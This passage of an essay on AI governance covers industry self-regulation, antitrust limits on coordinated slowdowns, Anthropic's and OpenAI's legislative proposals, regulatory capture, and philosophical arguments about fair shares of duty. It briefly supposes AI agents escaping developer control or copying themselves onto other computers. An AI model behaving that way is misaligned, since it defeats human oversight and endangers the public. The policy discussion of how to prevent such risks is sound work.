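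### Protecting a shared reputation

Responsible Care did succeed in protecting chemical firms' share prices from one another's accidents. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how other chemical firms' shares moved over the following five days, compared with the change expected from the market's overall movement. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible.

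The improvement came when a member of the programme had the accident, and it benefited non-members as much as members. Members were therefore protecting the whole industry from their own mistakes. Barnett and King think members did this mainly through communication, since they gave thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and helped one another respond to emergencies. Barnett and King did not measure the communication directly, and accidents explain very little of the movement in share prices. But their explanation fits the finding that members' factories were not getting cleaner any faster than non-members'.

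This finding weakens the hope that a shared reputation will make AI developers police one another. Fishing boats that share a lake can protect their catch only by leaving enough fish, but companies that share a reputation can protect it either by becoming safer or by reassuring people, and reassurance may be cheaper. If reassurance works, the industry loses much of its reason to become safer.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

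Andrew King, who worked on both studies, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes need outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal |
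| Few firms | 26 utilities around 2010; 22 members now | About 180 in the association, and many outside it |
| Limited competition | Yes, because of regulation | No |
| Inspection | Regular visits to every plant | Mostly self-assessment |
| Penalties | Embarrassment, loss of insurance, referral to the regulator | Mostly peer pressure |
| A state behind the scheme | A regulator that can close a reactor | Environmental regulators, but none enforcing the codes |

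Frontier AI developers share a reputation only in part. A disaster involving one American model could bring restrictions on all American developers. But customers can tell the companies apart, as they did when Anthropic rose in the download charts after its dispute with the Pentagon, so one developer may profit from another's scandal. The effects are also uneven between American developers and their foreign rivals. An attack using Z.ai's published weights might bring new restrictions on Anthropic, whereas an accident at Anthropic could send customers to Z.ai.

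The industry looks small enough for a shared safety institute, with five frontier developers in the United States and a small group close behind in China. But some developers publish their models' weights, and even if Z.ai joined, the people using modified copies of GLM-5.3 would not be members.

Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. Regulation had limited competition between electric utilities, so an operator could show its plant to another's staff without much fear of losing business. An inspector from OpenAI inside Anthropic would see what Anthropic most wants to keep secret. Inspection by independent evaluators such as METR is therefore more practical than inspection by rivals, but so far these evaluators have full or partial access at only two companies.

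Inspectors must also check for the hazards that could cause a major accident. BP reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety rather than control of major hazards, according to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*. An AI developer could likewise report fewer harmful chatbot answers while neglecting the risk that its agents might escape control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission, but they still can't see how the developer is training the next one.

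The AI industry has no penalties like INPO's. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, can still train models, raise money and find customers. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far a trade association may punish companies. The pressure would therefore probably have to come from elsewhere. Insurers or suppliers of computing power could apply it by requiring inspections, if developers couldn't operate without their services. That pressure wouldn't affect model weights already on other people's computers.

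The Oil Spill Commission concluded that the offshore oil industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone was not enough. California can now punish a large AI developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but this is a much weaker power than the NRC's power to close a reactor. An institute of American AI developers could report a careless member, but the report would matter only if an agency had the power to act on it. To restrain Z.ai, the institute would also have to persuade a Chinese regulator to act on a complaint from Z.ai's American competitors.

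## Should a developer seek rules that bind all its rivals?

A public agency with the power to stop a careless developer could do much that a voluntary institute can't. No company can create such an agency, but a company can ask for one and help to design it. Some people conclude that this is the main thing a developer owes beyond its own models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk to the public depends on what every frontier developer does.
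2. No developer controls the others, so one company's restraint has a limited effect.
3. A public body with legal powers could bind them all.
4. So a developer that owes anything towards the safety of the whole industry should help to create that body.

The logic of collective action supports this. In the earlier example with five developers, a company loses by being cautious alone, but a rule that makes all five cautious leaves each of them better off. A company also sacrifices much less by supporting the rule than by pausing alone, because it gives up little until its rivals do the same. But that makes the duty easy to fake, since a company could campaign for a law for ten years without changing its own practices and claim to have done its share.

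Someone who holds the own-systems view can reject this conclusion, since it applies only to a developer that already has some duty to make the industry safe. But even a fairly narrow view of a developer's duties may limit what it can lobby for. If Company A persuades Congress to drop a testing requirement, Company B's model also goes untested, so A has arguably made B's conduct worse.

Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that they set standards together while waiting for legislation, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". But he conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

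### What competition law allows

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

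A joint slowdown looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead tests this on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume only after an investigation and once they have put precautions in place. The legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

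| Version of the scheme | Why the companies pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Low, because the companies have agreed to nothing |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | Considerable; a court might condemn it *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises an auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
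| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Other kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead thinks that joint testing and the exchange of incident reports would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. A and B can therefore probably agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, provided they don't also swap release dates or pricing plans. They take a far bigger risk if they agree that neither will train a model that scores above a certain level.

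Even OpenAI's Charter might create antitrust problems. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a careful rival, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to start assisting it. Felstead points out that a court might then view the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown that actually prevented a disaster. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether output falls, not at why. Bergmayer thinks the companies should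 have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a consequence.

A shared standard can also do harm if it keeps companies from exceeding it. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. So AI developers that adopt a common filter should each stay free to build a better one.

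### Has any government offered clearance?

Felstead suggests several ways for the American government to give companies more certainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts already judge joint research by the rule of reason. The Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and allow for review.
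- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.
- A group of companies could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask how the department would respond, through a procedure called business review.

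The amendment is the only one of these that Felstead aims directly at a joint pause. Guidelines and business reviews are quicker because they don't need Congress, but they give weaker protection. A new administration can change its priorities, and private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. The law firm Holland & Knight likewise concludes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the existing safe harbours offer only partial protection.

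No American agency appears to have cleared a joint slowdown. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

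The Justice Department has been slightly more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward referred to a 2014 statement in which the agencies reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop systems or when they release them. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for special protection as an open question.

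OpenAI sees antitrust law as less of an obstacle. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because Amodei wants companies to coordinate their speed as well as their safety methods. A law that ordered every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem.

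### A letter and an accord

Two documents from 2026 show how much support the idea of a common slowdown has, and how little holds anyone to it.

In July, employees of frontier developers signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatures, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. In September, Amodei used the statement's title for his proposal that AI progress should slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

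So the desire for a slower pace isn't confined to one company or to junior staff. But the letter doesn't bind its signatories' employers, and nobody can enforce it. Only 18 signatories came from employers other than the four largest, so we can learn very little from the letter about attitudes at SpaceXAI or at Chinese developers, whose cooperation a slowdown would also need.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more powerful signatories. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Amodei sees it as supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators.

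Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. If Meta dismissed its auditor, the only penalties would be bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic in February. But companies can't count on him to punish a rival that moves too fast, since he has called the people who want a slowdown "negative forces".

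### What Amodei wants from legislators

Only a law can bind a developer that doesn't want to slow down, and Amodei has asked for stricter laws as AI has improved. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, so it favoured making companies disclose their safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that by June 2026 the risks were "clearly here". He wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

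In September he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian states, especially China, while keeping their export controls.

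Anthropic could take the first step alone, and has begun to. The others depend on governments and competitors, and in November Amodei turned to what Congress should require. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
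2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must accept them, under a system modelled on bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
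5. **Pacing.** Regulators block models that pass certain thresholds of capability unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but doesn't propose any values for the thresholds.

Amodei compares the waiting period between models to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose AI becomes so good at research that building a new model takes almost no time. Without a rule, each model could build a better one, and this could happen many times a year. A 90-day wait would limit this to about four new models a year, a 60-day wait to six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself to 26. Amodei admits that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he wants in law.

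The rule would matter less while a new model takes months to build, since researchers could keep using the old one in the meantime. The rule also limits how often a model can improve its successors but not how large each improvement is. A developer might try to split one big advance into several small ones, so that no model counted as "much more capable". A regulator would also have to decide what counts as safety work, which could be hard because a model that finds faults in a training method may also discover how to train a stronger model.

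Some legislators consider all this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a ban because he believes developers can build such systems safely if they take enough time. If he is wrong, rules that slow development would only postpone the danger.

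### What OpenAI wants

In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that also favours national rules. The company supports the transparency laws in California and New York, and a similar measure in Illinois. It wants Congress to require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models, create a system of independent assessors and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. It doesn't propose a waiting period or a power to block models.

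Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A few days later, according to The Free Press Journal, Altman said international coordination was where OpenAI would most clearly need official support.

Altman and Brockman proposed their capability thresholds on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay. Free Press Journal reports that the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests measuring these thresholds by perplexity, which Amodei praised as a step towards a common yardstick.

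The two companies differ most clearly over who would enforce the limits. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies and give the government no specific role. Such standards may bring back the antitrust problem. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train models beyond a threshold until all of them had certain safeguards, the deal would closely resemble the pausing agreement that worries Felstead. Lehane says the companies can talk about safety without a waiver, but that doesn't settle whether they can make such a deal. OpenAI could adopt the standard alone and hope that others follow, but a careless rival could ignore it.

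They also differ over what to limit. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may surpass people, a limit that could shift as safety techniques improve. Amodei's fifth principle limits a model's capabilities only if safety lags behind them, and he sets no maximum for how far AI may surpass people. If safety research went very well, Amodei's rules might permit a system that OpenAI would still consider too far beyond human understanding to control.

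### What the companies lobby for

A draft bill that a company gives to legislators is better evidence of what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive. In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill, and Anthropic confirmed it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft was much weaker than the law Amodei described six weeks later.

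Under the draft, large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside evaluation. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

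Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this is a very high threshold. Anthropic didn't invent the figures. In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft that defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But their draft used the figures to decide which risks a company must plan for, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, while Anthropic used them to decide when the government may intervene, which is a much stronger reason to keep the threshold low.

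State laws caused the sharpest dispute. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, including parts of California's, in exchange for a federal law that many critics didn't consider strong. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing in November that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling".

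| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November | OpenAI, June and November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators | No one specified |
| When they can stop it | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | An unacceptable risk, or capabilities that have outrun safety | Companies would hold back until they had adequate safeguards |
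| Wait before a new model works on its successors | None | 60 to 90 days | None, but CAISI would monitor progress towards self-improvement |
| State laws on the same risks | Overrides some | States may go further in most areas | A comprehensive federal law should override them |

Experts disagreed about the quality of the draft. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ramakrishnan, who called it "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "pretty reasonable". Bullock gave Anthropic credit for proposing a bill at all, which he said was more than other frontier laboratories had done. But he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in the summer, especially on the power to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He did prefer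 Anthropic's provisions on what auditors may see.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out how to turn them into law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, and said some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states entirely free. Mowshowitz found this reply inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he considers unacceptable.

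That criticism is persuasive. A company that wants a strong law has little reason to start with a weak one, and the clauses Anthropic did write protected it from interference by both the states and the federal government. The essay is an improvement, but Anthropic won't have shown that it is serious until it gives legislators a text that includes the waiting period.

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 over a year in California to promote the building of data centres. Neither figure shows how much it spent on any particular bill, and the California money plainly served its business. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and on job losses.

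Meanwhile the companies have kept releasing advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Google alone has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can support a limit for everyone without observing it alone, just as people can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. It would be hypocritical to call for a strict rule in public and lobby for a lax one in private, which is why the October draft did so much damage.

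### Who writes the rules, and who checks the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of the AI companies' proposals fear it for two reasons.

One objection is that large companies will write rules that small ones can't meet. Suppose the tests, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would pay half. The large company might support the rules solely because they burden its smaller rivals. Ferguson suspects that AI companies want barriers that will "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, went further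 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking an excuse to build a cartel.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The company with $100 million in revenue would pay nothing unless its research budget passed that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise want frontier rules to cover large developers rather than every model or use. Ball later worked for the White House and then for OpenAI, which shows how easily people move between regulators and the companies they regulate, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

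A size threshold largely answers the complaint about start-ups, but it has drawbacks. A growing company would face the full cost of compliance as soon as it reached the threshold. A small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model might never reach it. If Congress sets a higher threshold, it protects incumbents less from competition but leaves more dangerous work unregulated.

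A threshold also doesn't stop large companies from writing rules that suit themselves. The October draft suggests that those rules may be too lenient rather than too strict. Mother Jones warns that the draft would concentrate power in one agency of a friendly administration and prevent states from adopting tougher rules.

The other fear is that nobody will check the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but says nothing about how to align the officials who could switch it off. An official with that power could punish a company for its politics or spare one that had done him a favour.

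Amodei has considered this problem more than Le Pogam acknowledges. In June he wanted to limit the blocking power to the four named dangers and include protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has particular reason to care, because the US government labelled it a supply chain risk and, according to The Straits Times, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepts that weaker emergency powers might make sense for someone who doesn't trust the executive to use them responsibly.

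Most checks on a regulator also slow it down. A judge who takes two weeks to weigh the evidence protects a company from a vindictive official, but may be too late to stop a model that is already copying itself onto other computers. A law could let the regulator order a short emergency suspension and require a judge to approve anything longer. The draft bill's safeguards are harder to defend because they apply even when waiting would be dangerous.

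State laws and lawsuits are useful checks on a federal agency because they don't delay it. If the agency is too lenient with the companies, California can still act and victims can still sue. Amodei now wants to keep both. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability. Both protect against a lenient regulator, but they don't help a company that the regulator treats unfairly.

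The danger of capture also affects how a developer should help. Legislators need to know what frontier models can do, and the companies have much of the evidence. A developer can publish that evidence, answer questions and make any wording it proposes for the rules public from the start, without expecting legislators to adopt it. The developer would be more credible if it supported a rule that cost it more than its competitors.

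### Rivals abroad

Even a strict American law would leave Z.ai free to train whatever it liked in China. Congress can regulate what foreign companies sell in the United States, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

Amodei thinks the United States can tolerate some delay. He says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a waiting period set back each new American model by 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, the delays to two models would use up a six-month lead. The loss would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models, but it would grow with each new model.

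Amodei wants to slow China down as well, to protect the lead. He supports limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and on its remote use of data centres elsewhere. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he asks Congress to pass: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

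Export controls can give American developers more time to be careful, but they don't require Chinese developers to take any care. A company with few chips may use them all for training and none for safety tests. The controls might also make the Chinese government less willing to accept limits on AI, if it thinks the US government's real aim is to stay ahead. They also weaken American companies' competitors, so a developer that recommends them has the same conflict of interest as one that recommends rules at home.

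Only governments can negotiate a limit that binds both the United States and China. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Amodei welcomed this. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't restrict what either country trains. A limit on training would require each country to check what happens inside the other's data centres, which are commercially and militarily sensitive.

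Even if Washington let American companies slow down together, the European Commission could investigate them under its own competition law, as it did the carmakers. So the companies would need clearance from more than one government, or laws in several places that required them to slow down.

If Company B were in California, an American law could make it test its model before release. If B were in Beijing, Company A could still ask its own government to negotiate with B's, but the hospitals would have to repair their software without waiting for the result.

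## Does morality require a company to do more because others do too little?

Suppose Company B's model threatens hospitals. They need help with repairs while governments negotiate, but B isn't offering any. Suppose also that Company A has done its fair share of the work by testing its own model, warning the hospitals and arguing for a law. Philosophers disagree about whether A must do more because B has done too little. Others deny that a company owes the public this kind of help at all.

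### Friedman and the owners' money

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, made the best-known case for a narrow view of what companies owe. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. A company's executives are employees of its owners.
2. The owners usually want as much profit as possible, within the law and "ethical custom".
3. An executive who gives up profit for a social cause spends other people's money on it, whether shareholders', customers' or workers'.
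4. This amounts to a tax, and only a government that answers to voters should impose taxes and decide how to spend them.
5. So executives shouldn't sacrifice profit for the general good.

Friedman also doubts that executives would spend the money well. An executive asked to fight inflation knows about his own company, not inflation, and can't tell what his "appropriate share" of the burden is. The objection about expertise hardly applies to A, which knows more about hacking models than most governments do, but the one about shares is harder to answer.

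Some people reply that certain problems are too urgent to leave to the political process, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting companies to set standards before Congress acts. Friedman answers that they have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get their way without one. This is a fair complaint against a company that wants to set the pace of AI for everybody, but A doesn't take a decision away from voters when it warns a hospital about an attack.

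Friedman's own exception weakens the argument further. He allows that people may set up an organization for a purpose other than profit, such as running a school, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic's investors bought shares in a company with a stated public benefit, so an executive there who spends money on other people's safety may be doing what the owners agreed to. But on this reasoning the executive's duty is to the owners, who could change the company's purpose, and not to the hospitals. The argument still applies in full to a developer with no such purpose.

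A deeper objection rests on Friedman's reason for approving of profit. The blog post *What is the social responsibility of business?* (2005) quotes his later explanation that maximizing profit is an end from the private point of view but "a means from the social point of view". If profit is only a means, the case for pursuing it is weaker when it doesn't serve society.

### Heath on market failures

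The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks competition justifies the pursuit of profit because markets can produce efficient outcomes, in which nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. But markets do this only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are getting and companies bearing the costs they create. A company that profits because these conditions fail "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation", Heath writes in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*. On his view, a company should therefore not profit this way even where the law allows it, but it has no general duty to promote social justice.

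An attack on a hospital by one of A's customers is an externality. By Heath's standard, A shouldn't save money by skimping on customer checks, even if the checks are voluntary. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't lobby to keep the public bearing such losses. It may also have to avoid profiting from B's carelessness, for example by running its own services on a cheap B model that B never tested. But A has no duty to correct B's failures just because it can.

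Endörfer and Larue object that in imperfect markets Heath's approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough. In the earlier example with five developers, a company loses if it alone is cautious. It may go out of business if it must be cautious anyway, but if it is excused because its rivals are careless, the public loses protection just when the market is failing badly. Endörfer and Larue also argue that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. Efficiency is therefore a doubtful guide to what a company owes people whose lives are at risk.

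### Ten people and five bystanders

Suppose ten people are drowning and five bystanders could rescue them. If everyone helps equally, each bystander saves two. But three walk away. If the other two stop after saving two each, six people die. If they instead split all ten rescues between them, each must save five, and everyone lives.

Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, defends a principle on which each owes only two. He argues that the duty to help belongs to the whole group, and that each member owes a fair share of it, which is what they would have to do if everyone took part. That share is still two after the three leave. Murphy objects that more demanding principles make conscientious people bear the burden of other people's neglect.

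Philosophers disagree about how strictly Murphy applies this to emergencies. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reads him as saying that a bystander needn't save a second drowning child if another bystander refuses to help, even when the rescue is easy. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, report that he allows exceptions for some special emergencies, but not for repeated ones. Careless AI developers are likely to create dangers repeatedly, so the exceptions might not help the hospitals much.

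The obvious objection is that the people in the water aren't to blame either. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that they shouldn't have to suffer for the bystanders' failings, and would suffer far more than a rescuer who does some extra work.

Another objection is that a person's share is not fixed. Suppose one strong swimmer saves all ten people without sacrificing anything. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues that the other bystanders then have nothing left to do, so what they owe must depend partly on what she did. If other people's actions can reduce a duty to nothing, it is hard to see why they can never increase it.

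It is also unclear when to count the bystanders, since they may arrive at different times. The problem is worse in AI, where companies keep entering and leaving the industry. If there are four developers, each owes a quarter of the work, and when another joins, each owes a fifth. But if Murphy would recalculate the shares when a company joins, he needs to explain why he wouldn't do so when one refuses to help.

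The political philosopher David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers cases in which people could avert a harm together and divide the work fairly. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, his concern is that people who walk away are still responsible for their own failure. Suppose five bystanders could rescue someone from the water, but three leave. A fallen tree could have kept those three from helping, but nobody can hold a tree to account. Miller thinks it would be wrong to treat the three who left like a tree and shift the burden of their failure to the other two. He accepts that the two have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but denies that anyone may force them to. One reply is that people don't normally refuse to help a victim because somebody else is to blame.

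Horton takes a middle position. He agrees that it is unfair to ask for more than a fair share, but thinks the unfairness can be outweighed, and that it matters more as the extra burden grows. If the three additional rescues mean only wet clothes and a missed train, the unfairness barely counts against saving three lives. If each carries a serious risk of drowning, the unfairness adds to an already strong objection to requiring them. Horton could therefore ask slightly less of a bystander whose companions walked off than of one whose companions were trapped behind a tree, whereas Stemplowska would ask the same of both.

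### Taking up the slack

Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share of a common task because others do less than theirs. Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality* contains the most demanding argument for it. Finley (2023) explains in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that Singer defends both a strong and a weak principle. The strong principle requires people to keep helping until further sacrifice would leave them worse off than those they help. The weak one lets them stop once they would have to sacrifice something morally important. Singer accepts that if everybody gave £5 to relieve a disaster, that might be enough. But not everybody gives, so he concludes that people ought to give more, because doing so will prevent more suffering.

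Under either principle, each of the two bystanders should make five rescues if the rescues are easy. The strong principle would also require A to keep paying for hospital repairs until the next dollar would do as much good in its own business. Many people would object that A could then run its business only as a means of helping others. Singer's principle needn't bankrupt A, since A would then be unable to help anyone next year. But A could keep a profit only if keeping it did at least as much good as giving it away, and very few companies operate that way.

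Stemplowska defends a more limited duty to help only people in dire need, and only while the burden is reasonable. She doubts that university staff must mark the exams that a lazy colleague leaves unmarked. A rival's bad homework app would therefore not create extra duties for A, but an attack that could shut down intensive care would. She also compares duties to help with duties not to harm. If someone poisons a glass, I mustn't pass it to a thirsty person, although I could have before. Another person's wrongdoing has changed what I must avoid doing, so it could also change whom I must help.

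Finley reports that another philosopher, Anja Karnein, thinks the unfairness is a matter between the helpers and the people who let them down. It might entitle the helpers to compensation, but it doesn't reduce what they owe the victims. Finley agrees, and calls the neglect a double wrong because, if B leaves hospitals exposed and A has to do extra work to protect them, B has wronged both the hospitals and A.

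L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more practical worry, that a person who expects others to make up the shortfall will be tempted to do less. B might cut its own safety research if it knows that A will publish its results for free. Finley replies that A's help doesn't excuse B, because B still owes its original share, but he has no answer to the temptation. A can reduce it by choosing help that is less likely to replace B's own spending. For example, helping hospitals fix their software gives B less opportunity to save money than testing B's models for free, which B should have paid for itself.

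AI differs from the drowning case in that B is creating the danger, whereas the three bystanders only fail to help. That makes B's conduct worse, but it doesn't release A from its duty to help. As Stemplowska notes, nobody decent thinks that innocent people owe less to children orphaned by murder than to children orphaned by an accident. But A can't put safeguards into a model that B controls, so it can only help protect the people whom that model endangers.

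Stemplowska thinks people who have neglected their own share may still force someone else to take up the slack. By this reasoning, a government that had done little about AI could still justifiably make A pay for hospital repairs. A could fairly complain that the government should have acted itself, but A shouldn't resist if doing so would harm the hospitals.

### Connection and power

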